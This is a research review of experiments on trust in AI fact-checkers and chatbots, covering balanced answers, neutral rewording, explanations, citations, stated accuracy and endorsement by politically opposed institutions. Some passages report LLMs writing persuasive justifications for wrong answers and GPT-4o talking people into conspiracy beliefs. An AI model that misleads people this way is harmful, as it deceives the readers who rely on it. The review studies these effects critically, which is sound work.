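| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People's approval of the balanced answer was less than a tenth lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, and they rated the two almost equally fair. Both sides also liked Grok's usual answers about equally, but less than the balanced answer. This differs from the 2025 finding that Grok seemed the most left-leaning model. Both results may be correct, because the newer study used a later version of Grok and mainly asked people whether they approved of the answers.

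Balanced answers did worse on issues where people considered the other side illegitimate. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on cutting police funding. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". The researchers also found that chatbots' answers got lower approval when the question was politically charged. Questions on X are often charged, so it may be harder for a chatbot to seem fair there than when answering a pollster's carefully worded questions.

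A smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), compared three chatbots that people used to prepare for an online discussion. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Trust in the opposing chatbot was significantly lower than in either of the others. The experiment had 83 participants, too few to learn much about the smaller gap between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots.

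These results are encouraging for chatbots that discuss values. Fact-checking is harder because a claim can be false, and presenting both sides may then mislead people. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies by Shreya Dubey and colleagues of a chatbot that offered eight news stories about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. In both studies, with 177 and 58 participants, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other participants did.

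Dubey suspects that these people considered the chatbot fair because it treated their views as equal to mainstream science. The studies can't confirm this because they had no one-sided chatbot for comparison. Trust also didn't make people read both sides evenly. In the first study, participants with stronger conspiracy beliefs spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. Dubey warns that the balance that made the chatbot appealing could also make misinformation seem legitimate. The chatbot may therefore have gained some of its credibility with distrustful people by being less reliable.

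### Neutral wording

A fact-checker might be able to change its language without changing its verdict. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested something similar on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They had an LLM rewrite the ten headlines that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least.

In the first experiment, the LLM replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack". The 176 conservative participants trusted the new headlines no more than the originals, and did not see them as significantly less biased. In the second experiment, the LLM could rephrase whole sentences in a style closer to that of conservatives. The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". This time conservatives'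 trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Liberals' trust also rose, by 0.16 points, though Feroz and Kunst had wondered whether liberals would find the new versions watered down. Across both groups, the effect was largest among people with little trust in the media.

The rewritten headline is more polite, but it also makes a weaker claim. It is easier to accept that some people view the policy as permitting discrimination than that the policy does permit it. When a separate group of conservatives compared the originals with the rephrased versions, they thought that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 38.1% of cases. Some of the gain in trust may therefore have come from weaker claims. A fact-checker that used the same technique might change "this is false" to "critics dispute this", and so fail to tell readers what it had found.

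Companies also can't rely on an LLM to find out whether neutral wording works. Feroz and Kunst had six models play the part of real participants, based on their ages, attitudes and other details. All six reacted favourably to the word changes that had made no difference to people. Hall and colleagues likewise found that LLMs' judgments of political slant often differed from those of Americans. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies that use AI to grade their own models for political bias, and the US government now requires ideologically neutral AI from its contractors.

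Avoiding a verdict is also a risky way to seem neutral. In He and colleagues' first experiment, calling a true headline "unverifiable" lowered trust in it by 0.63 points, about two-thirds as much as wrongly calling it false. It is presumably better to give a clear verdict in plain language and present a balance of views only on the parts of a question that depend on values. But distrustful readers may still not see this as neutral. Hall told Harrison that people might perceive the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as bias in itself, and planned to test this with Westwood and Grimmer on questions where the facts are clear.

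## Experiments on explanations, visible evidence and stated accuracy

Changing a fact-checker's tone or apparent politics still leaves readers to take its verdict on trust. Developers can instead give readers something to judge the verdict by. People usually call this transparency, which covers at least three things. An explanation is text from the fact-checker about how it works or why it reached a verdict. Evidence is material from elsewhere that readers can inspect, such as a passage from a court record. An accuracy claim is a figure for how often the fact-checker has been right. Someone who suspects the fact-checker of bias has reason to suspect its explanation too, and perhaps its choice of evidence, and can rarely check the accuracy figure.

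Explanations, visible evidence and stated accuracy could each raise trust without making it better placed. Trust is better placed when readers accept more of the AI's correct verdicts or fewer of its wrong ones, without doing worse on the other. Suppose people accept 60% of an AI's correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. A feature that raises both figures to 80% makes the AI more persuasive but leaves readers no better at noticing its mistakes. A feature that moves them to 70% and 40% helps readers, even though they accept fewer verdicts overall if the AI is right half the time. Researchers can see this difference only if the AI in their experiment is sometimes wrong, and in several experiments it never was.

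### Explaining how the system works

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. A second group read about a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary users, then saw that system's warning on every false headline. A third group saw the same warnings with a fixed explanation of how the system produced them.

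Warnings with and without an explanation both widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. Adding the explanation seemed to widen it slightly more, but the evidence for that was weak. People did not report more trust in the explained warnings, though they may have found them more informative. The system was imaginary and never made a mistake, so participants were always right to accept its warnings. Epstein and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Seo, Xiong and Lee, in which invented details about a machine-learning system helped people detect false news but lowered their trust in the system.

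Information about the fact-checking process may do more to narrow the difference between the parties. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) reports a 526-person experiment on fact-checks of political influencers who attack the news media. Crediting the fact-check to an AI made it no more effective, even among firm believers in the machine heuristic. But partisans differed less over the fact-checker's credibility when they had information about how it worked. The gap may have narrowed because the sceptical side became less sceptical, which would be good news, or because the fact-checker's supporters came to find it less credible, which seems to be part of what the AI label did in the experiment by Chung and colleagues.

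The content of an explanation also matters. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults posts that an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly flagged. Participants saw a reference to information that contradicted the post, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that people preferred some explanation to none and trusted the AI about as much as the humans. The machine heuristic raised trust in the AI, while the belief that machines lack human judgment lowered it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

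Participants understood the explanation based on contradicting information better than the one based on wording, but it was also more likely to make them think the system lacked human judgment. Sundar, one of the researchers, says people consider AI good at spotting telltale language and humans better at comparing sources. So an AI that says it has compared sources claims a skill that many readers don't think it has. This stereotype may fade as people get used to chatbots that search the web.

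### Explaining a particular verdict

An AI can usually write a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. High-school graduates each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

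| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the researchers' figures for overall accuracy.)

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Only the arguments for and against clearly moved the two figures in the desired directions, though people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall. With 25 people in each group, there were only about 100 wrong answers per row, and an 11-point difference between two rows could easily be due to chance, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate. Unlike in the balanced answers to political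 questions in the previous section, the AI here still gave a definite answer and added reasons to doubt it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations directly with evidence. They gave 162 Americans short AI-generated answers to questions (such as where a study took place) about news articles on threatened animals, and asked whether each answer was correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an LLM.

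| Supporting material | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Trust in the AI (1–7) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 4.1 | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 4.3 | 33 seconds |
| LLM explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 5.4 | 25 seconds |

Explanations raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers by more than a point. Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups differed greatly in how they handled wrong answers. Judging from the averages, people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation, compared with 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. People with the passages were also the most likely to reject a correct answer, perhaps because three passages did not always contain enough to confirm it.

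The explanations were probably more misleading than most, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A chatbot explaining its own verdict is in a somewhat similar position, though, since it is justifying an answer it has already given.

Whether an explanation helps people on balance depends on how reliable the AI is. In this experiment, people accepted about 98% of correct answers when given the explanation, compared with about 91% when given the article. If the experiment's rates held, people would judge more answers correctly with the explanation once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time. Below that level, the extra wrong answers they accepted would outnumber the extra correct ones. The exact threshold means little, since it comes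 from one experiment on animal news. But the calculation shows how a persuasive explanation from a very reliable AI can leave readers better informed on average, even though it makes them worse at catching the AI's remaining errors.

### Evidence that readers can open

For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people from English-speaking countries and showed each person eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents with one click, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

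Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations made no detectable difference to this. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. People who can see the evidence seem able to tell good verdicts from bad ones fairly well. But everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it.

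Explanations did reduce how much of the evidence people opened. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People may therefore rely on an explanation instead of the evidence, even when the evidence is easy to reach. This saves them time if the explanation summarises the documents fairly. However, Warren and colleagues report that some participants spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing the explanation with the evidence, which requires reading both.

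The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Participants complained and tried to guess how good each source was from its style, often treating statistics as a sign of quality. Outside the laboratory the names are visible, and readers may care whether the cited outlet is on their side. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) examined this possibility in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*.

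Real chatbots usually provide links, but people seldom follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions about anything they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got pages the researchers had picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

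Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, and random ones by about 0.13. Even irrelevant links may therefore make an answer slightly more credible.

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. This overstates how much they read, because checking meant moving the mouse over a number to reveal a web address. People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may not have caused this, although Ding and colleagues sometimes describe it as a decrease in trust. Participants chose whether to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look. Trust in later answers also did not drop noticeably after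 someone checked a random citation.

ChatGPT had not based its answers on any of the citations, even the relevant ones. The researchers found them by searching the web for pages that matched each finished answer. Such a citation shows only that a page on the subject exists, so it should do little to persuade a careful reader.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant findings that the answer left out. In their test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with this tool and one with ordinary source citations.

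Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with the detailed tool. But participants kept about as much of the AI's text in both cases, scoring 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means they changed nothing. They also found the detailed version harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people with limited time may not act on their doubts. The drop in trust could have been an improvement, since the tool exposed real gaps in the AI's answers. However, the researchers measured how many words people changed, not whether they fixed the errors, so we don't know if the tool helped anyone judge when to trust the AI.

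A list of sources can also offset the distrust caused by an AI label. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-generated news stories, about the film "Barbie", a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A label disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in the news organisation from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10, although people considered the labelled articles just as accurate and fair. When the story ended with a list of its sources, the label reduced trust little or not at all. The list had no significant effect on trust overall, so it seems to have reassured people about AI more than it raised their trust in general. As in the citation experiment, people did not need to read the sources for the list to have this effect.

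### Stating how accurate the system is

An accuracy figure is easier to provide than evidence, and it might help people who don't know what to expect. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, first asked 302 Americans how accurate an automated fact-checker would be. The average guess was 70%, but guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. The answers date from November 2023, and people may expect more of AI now.

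Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. The fact-checker then pointed out that gun ownership had not changed. In a second experiment, 1,072 people saw the same claim and correction. The researchers told half of them that the system was 67% accurate in analysing public safety data, and told the other half that it was 97% accurate.

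People who heard the higher figure believed the false claim less afterwards, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The higher figure also weakened the link between belief and politics. Amaddio and colleagues combined each person's views on gun control and general ideology into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal views. Each extra point went with 0.43 points more belief in the false claim when people were told the system was 67% accurate, and 0.28 points more when they were told it was 97% accurate.

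The difference between the two slopes, 0.15, was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but small (r = 0.07), accounting for about half of one per cent of the variation in belief. The p-value is probably a little too low, because the researchers strengthened the wording after the first of two pilot rounds and kept the data from both in the final analysis. Prior views predicted belief even when people had heard that the system was nearly perfect.

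Telling people that the system was 97% accurate may not have helped at all. On a scale from −3 to 3, average belief in the false claim was about −0.8 in the 97% group and about −0.3 in the 67% group. It was also about −0.8 in the first experiment, where nobody heard a figure, and the slope there was 0.29. Perhaps people gave an unknown system the benefit of the doubt until they heard that it was wrong a third of the time. However, the two experiments used different recruitment platforms, and people rated the system as less reliable without a figure (3.6 out of 7) than with 67% (4.5) or 97% (5.0). Settling this would require a single experiment with all three groups.

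Participants in this experiment did not get separate accuracy figures for claims that favour the left and claims that favour the right, which a reasonable sceptic would want. The 97% figure that made people more willing to accept the correction was also fictitious. Amaddio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best systems of the time were 65–75% accurate. The correction was right in this case, but the same false figure would presumably have made a mistaken correction more persuasive too.

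### Factual argument in conversation

In a conversation, an AI can fit both its explanation and its evidence to what the reader believes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed, answering the evidence they gave for it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

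Something other than the facts could explain this, such as the AI's patience, its politeness or the experience of being listened to. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without using facts and evidence, and most of the effect disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger project by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 British adults. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

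People evidently respond to specific, factual-sounding claims, and they can't easily tell during a conversation which are true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. GPT-4o argued either for or against the theory. A version without safety restrictions raised belief about as much when arguing for the theory as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version raised belief nearly as much. People rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and their trust in AI also rose more.

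The researchers then told the model to use only accurate information, which made it much less effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories. So the truth has some advantage in these conversations, but only when the AI is required to stick to it. Readers can learn little about whether a chatbot is under that constraint from how convincing they find its facts. Opening a cited document is one of the few ways to find out, but most people don't do it.

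### Readers who distrust the system from the start

None of these researchers set out to recruit people who distrusted AI. Most of them, including Epstein, Liao, Palod, Irons, Ding and their colleagues, measured trust only after people had used the system. The experiment on attacks against journalism compared people by their politics. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked about trust beforehand, but 21 of their 26 participants used LLMs daily or weekly. The participants in the conspiracy experiments had unusual or uncertain beliefs about events, which is different from distrusting AI. Average results from these samples mainly describe people who are willing to listen to an AI, and most of what we know about people who aren't comes from comparisons within three of the studies.

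In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people with less trust in the AI used the evidence more (r = −0.29) and the explanations less (r = 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are modest, and the researchers asked about trust at the end, when a bad explanation could already have lowered it. Still, they fit the idea that a suspicious reader discounts anything the AI writes but will look at material from other sources.

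Toff and Simon measured trust in the news media beforehand. They expected that people who distrust journalists would welcome news written by a machine, but the AI label made no difference to those people's trust in either direction. It lowered trust mainly among people who had trusted the news to begin with. The list of sources therefore made up for a loss that the most distrustful readers had never suffered, and its success on average is not evidence that it would win them over. (They distrusted news in general, which isn't quite the same as distrusting AI.)

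The clearest comparison comes from Amaddio and colleagues, who asked about trust in AI before showing the false claim. After the correction, people's politics was more strongly related to their belief in the claim if they had low trust in AI. Each point towards the liberal end of the scale went with 0.42 points more belief among people with low trust, and 0.13 points more among people with high trust.

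Hearing the 97% accuracy figure made people in general think the system less biased, but this effect was smaller among participants who distrusted AI. There was no sign, however, that the figure reduced their belief in the false claim any less than it did other people's. They may have accepted more of the correction without thinking much better of the system that made it, as distrustful participants seem to have done in the studies of warning labels and in Costello and colleagues' conversations.

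Evidence probably has the best chance of producing well-placed trust in people who distrust an AI system, provided they see it. In the experiments where people used evidence well, it was part of the page and their task required a decision. Following a link at the end of a chatbot's answer takes more effort, and most people will take the link as a sign of quality without opening it. Quoting the decisive passage in the answer would save them the click, though a sceptic would still have to open the source to find out what the AI had left out.

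## Experiments on endorsement by opponents and politically mixed groups

Readers rarely read the evidence behind a fact-check, but they may notice who else agrees with it. A conservative who suspects a chatbot of liberal bias might accept its verdict if a conservative organisation had reached the same one. Researchers have tested this idea several times with human fact-checkers and politicians, but hardly at all with AI.

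Zhu and colleagues ran the closest test on an AI. They showed 682 Americans political misinformation that favoured either the participant's own side or the other. An AI then debunked it, citing a source from the participant's side, one from the other side, or a third party. Participants' opinions of the verdict and the AI depended on which side the misinformation favoured. The politics of the cited source mattered only in some combinations. In particular, when the misinformation favoured the participant's side, the correction worked better if the AI cited a source from that side.

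This fits the worked example, in which readers had good reason to believe a friendly source that rejected a claim from its own side. An AI could use this result by citing outlets on the side that the false claim favours, and it would not need to tailor its sources to each reader.

But a chatbot can cite an outlet such as Fox News without having its endorsement, and a sceptic still has to trust the chatbot to report the cited article fairly.

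### Four meanings of endorsement

An institution can back an AI fact-checker in at least four ways, and each tells a sceptic something different.

| Form of endorsement | What the institution does | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a verdict | Checks one claim and reaches the same conclusion | Experiments on belief, with human sources |
| Vouching for the system | States that the AI is generally fair or accurate | Experiments on politicians who endorsed vaccines |
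| Auditing the system | Tests the AI on many claims and publishes the results | Experiments on accuracy figures, with no named auditor |
| Governing the system | Helps to set its rules, or can overturn its verdicts | Surveys on who should moderate social media |

An institution's agreement with one of the AI's verdicts helps people judge that claim but is little help with the next one. An institution can also vouch for all of the AI's verdicts without having checked any of them. An audit is more informative because it can show how often the AI rejects each side's true claims. Governing the AI gives an institution power over future verdicts but doesn't show that past ones were right.

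### Agreement from partisan sources

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, tested warnings from two invented fact-checkers on 216 American participants. One group read that the "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. A second group read that the "Red Fact-Checker" leaned conservative and often labelled liberal politicians' statements false, and a third saw no fact-checker. Everyone then rated the accuracy of 12 headlines from 1 to 7. In the first two groups, the six false headlines carried a warning and a short correction from the fact-checker, worded the same for both.

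| False headline favours | No fact-checker | Fact-checker on the reader's side | Fact-checker on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| The other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The opposing fact-checker corrected people about as well as the friendly one. The difference was not significant in either row, although with about 70 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. On headlines that favoured the other side, only the opposing fact-checker lowered belief significantly. The drop came mainly from conservatives, whose ratings of false pro-liberal headlines fell from 2.45 to 1.73 when the Blue Fact-Checker rejected them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people found the fact-checker more objective when it rejected headlines that favoured its own side.

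People accepted many unwelcome corrections from a fact-checker they had just heard was biased, perhaps because they suspected its choice of claims more than its verdicts. They also saw each fact-checker reject three false headlines from each side, so its behaviour looked fairer than its description. The correction also gave them reasons to disbelieve the headline, whatever they thought of the fact-checker.

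Lee and colleagues used only false headlines that real fact-checkers had debunked, including both left-leaning ones and right-leaning or centrist ones. They could therefore have tested cross-party endorsement directly by telling another group that the Red and Blue Fact-Checkers agreed, but they did not.

Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, also found that the source of an explanation made little difference. In July 2016, they asked Americans how much they believed three true and three false statements by Donald Trump. Everyone then read the same explanations of why the statements were true or false, attributed to either Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website.

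Belief in the false statements fell substantially in both parties. It fell slightly further after a Republican correction, but the source explained under 1% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. A follow-up analysis found this advantage only among the 100 Republicans who did not support Trump. The 186 Republican Trump supporters, whom a Republican source might most need to persuade, responded about equally to all three sources. However, each person saw only one false statement per source, and Trump supporters in 2016 may have taken the vague label "Republicans" to mean the party leaders who opposed Trump.

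### Politicians who speak against their side

Swire and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by one of them, Adam Berinsky. In May 2010, he tested corrections of a false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform required elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. Some participants read a news story in which the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, contradicted the rumour. Others read the same story with an added quotation from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman who had helped to draft the policy. Comparing these groups shows what a politician's agreement adds to a neutral correction.

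The version with the Republican had no detectable added effect among all 1,596 participants. Among the 876 who passed two attention checks, it worked best, including among Democrats. But its advantage over the neutral story was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and a week later the differences between the groups were no longer significant. This modestly supports the idea that an unexpected ally makes a correction more credible, though readers who skim a fact-check may not notice the ally.

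Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found a clearer effect in an experiment on climate change. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, they showed 1,341 people a statement denying climate change, then a correction about the scientific consensus attributed to Republicans, Democrats or non-partisan climate scientists. Corrections from Republicans were the most effective overall, whatever the reader's party. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that people take statements against the party line more seriously because making them can hurt the speaker.

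Climate change may be an unusually favourable case, because so many Americans know which position to expect from a Republican. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* reports less encouraging results from a 2021 experiment on the threat from COVID-19, the threat from climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus never worked better than standard ones.

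### Politically mixed groups

Unlike a politician acting as an unexpected ally, a permanent group with members from both sides might be credible without surprising anyone. Lukumon, Byrd and Strickland (2024), in *Adversarial collaboration among fact-checkers*, asked 876 people in two preregistered studies about fact-checking groups whose members had the same political leaning or different ones. Left-leaning and right-leaning Americans both strongly preferred to consult a mixed group, and the preference was strongest on the left. Both sides trusted mixed groups as much as groups from their own side, and trusted groups from the other side less.

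A politically mixed group that people trusted as much as a group from their own side would be useful to anyone trying to reach the whole public. Suppose people rate their trust in a group from their own side at 7 out of 10 and in one from the other side at 4. In an evenly divided country, either partisan group would average 5.5, while the mixed group would average 7. But these studies measured preference and trust, and people may like the idea of a mixed group without believing its verdict on a particular claim.

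Habib, Elsharawy and Rahman (2024), in *I don't trust them*, also recommend that warning labels cite several fact-checking organisations. They showed 655 Americans headlines with labels naming organisations such as CNN, the World Health Organization or the National Association of Evangelicals. Conservatives tended to view the organisations more negatively than liberals did, although views of Poynter, a journalism organisation, did not vary with politics. The labels still appeared to discourage sharing. Each label named only one organisation, so the recommendation remains untested.

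### Vouching for a product

Experiments on vaccines give some idea of what happens when public figures vouch for a whole product. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American survey respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two of the experiments tested endorsements of the vaccines.

In October 2020, before vaccines were available, an endorsement from Trump made people closer to the Republican Party more willing to be vaccinated and people closer to the Democrats less willing. In April 2021, among people who were still unvaccinated, endorsements from Obama and Biden made both Democrats and Republicans less willing. Baxter-King and colleagues had not expected this among Democrats, and suggest that some people may take any endorsement as a sign that something is wrong with the vaccine. Information about how well vaccines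 worked did not always increase willingness, but when it did, the increase was similar in both parties.

These results concern politicians endorsing vaccines, so they may not fully apply to expert fact-checking institutions endorsing a chatbot. Still, they are a reason not to rely on recruiting one famous supporter from each party, since each might attract one side and repel the other. They also suggest that endorsers should provide information, such as the results of an audit, as well as their names.

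### Giving both sides control

Research on content moderation, the decisions platforms make about which posts to label or remove, comes closest to testing shared control. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 possible decision-makers on trustworthiness, fairness and whether they should have the authority to decide. The researchers asked participants to suppose they disagreed with the decision, because people easily accept the authority of someone who agrees with them.

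On a seven-point scale of legitimacy, a panel of three experts scored about 4.2. A computer algorithm scored about 3.0, only slightly above a coin flip at 2.8. Panels of ordinary people fell in between, but scored higher if they were politically balanced or representative of the country. They also scored higher if they were larger, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the posts. The highest-rated of these panels scored about as well as the experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but large, qualified panels that discussed their decisions scored well across the political spectrum.

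People surveyed in the summer of 2023 may not have taken "a computer algorithm" to mean a chatbot that explains itself. But an earlier study also found that people can regard a machine as fair without wanting it in charge. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared algorithms with paid contractors, expert panels and juries of users. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, participants considered algorithms the most impartial but still less legitimate than expert panels. Making an AI seem more neutral may therefore not be enough, and giving a mixed panel authority over it might add some of the missing legitimacy.

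The panel's authority could matter too. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram and advises the company on policy. AEI's *Social Media and the Appearance of Corruption* explains that Meta must follow the board's decisions on appeals but only has to reply to its policy advice. A politically mixed board for an AI fact-checker could likewise have the power to overturn verdicts or only to comment on them. Nobody has tested whether either power would make readers more likely to believe the verdicts.

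### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe an AI more when politically opposed institutions vouch for it. The chatbots in Kim and colleagues' study claimed to belong to a party, but no party or institution had endorsed them. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same AI fact-checks and randomly assigning them to one of five groups.

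| Group | What participants learn about the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about endorsements |
| 2 | One institution on their own side vouches for it |
| 3 | Two institutions on their own side vouch for it |
| 4 | One institution from each side vouches for it |
| 5 | The same two opposed institutions tested it together and report its errors on each side's claims |

Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show whether adding an opponent's endorsement to one from the reader's own side helps or hurts. Groups 3 and 4 both have two endorsers, so comparing them would show whether political diversity matters apart from the number of endorsers. Group 5 would show what an audit adds to a recommendation.

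The institutions should be real, because invented ones have no reputation to risk. In the United States, they might be the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. They would have to test the AI before the experiment and agree to the statements, or the researchers would be deceiving participants about the endorsements. The statements should also come from the institutions rather than the chatbot. Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) found in *AI Claims Authority* that corrections from an AI were less credible when they relied on authority, so a chatbot that cites its supporters could undo some of the benefit.

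Researchers should recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and recruit extra people who expect the AI to treat their side unfairly. The main outcome should be how much participants' beliefs change after correct and incorrect verdicts on claims favouring each side, which would show whether any extra trust was well placed. Researchers should also ask participants whether they would use the AI again, and repeat the belief questions a month later.

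The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people's average changes in belief have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 overall. To detect a 3-point difference between the parties in the effect of an endorsement, they would need about four times as many.

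### Objections to relying on endorsers

**Endorsers may lose standing with their own side.** A conservative institution that supports an AI's unwelcome verdicts may start to look less conservative. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) give the example of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. This risk makes an endorsement persuasive, but it also makes institutions reluctant to give one. If an endorser's own side disowns it, its endorsement does little to persuade them.

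An institution could reduce the risk by publicly agreeing to the test before anyone knows the results, committing itself to a method instead of a conclusion. It could also publish the errors it finds against its own side, which would give its supporters a reason to want it involved. Lukumon and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because people did not trust a group less for including opponents. But those participants were not watching a familiar organisation reject something they believed, so the proposed experiment should measure trust in the endorsers before and after.

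**People may prefer bipartisan fact-checkers without believing them more.** People say they want bipartisan fact-checkers, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment a partisan fact-checker from the other side corrected them about as well as one from their own. If people accept corrections almost regardless of the source, a politically mixed panel adds little. That may be true when a correction comes with reasons, as it did in that experiment. Endorsement could matter more for a verdict given without reasons, or for whether people consult the AI at all, because stated trust predicts that choice fairly well. It could also make a platform's use of the AI more acceptable to people who lose an argument because of it. But a company shouldn't present evidence of these benefits as evidence that people believe the AI's verdicts, or the reverse.

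**A mixed panel may agree only on easy cases.** Gottlieb (2023) describes research in which mismatched pairs of people did better than matched pairs at checking social media posts on topics including cheese and personal hygiene. Gottlieb proposes testing Israeli and Palestinian pairs on posts about the 2023 explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, where they might well agree on nothing. Community Notes has a similar problem, since it requires approval from users who usually disagree.

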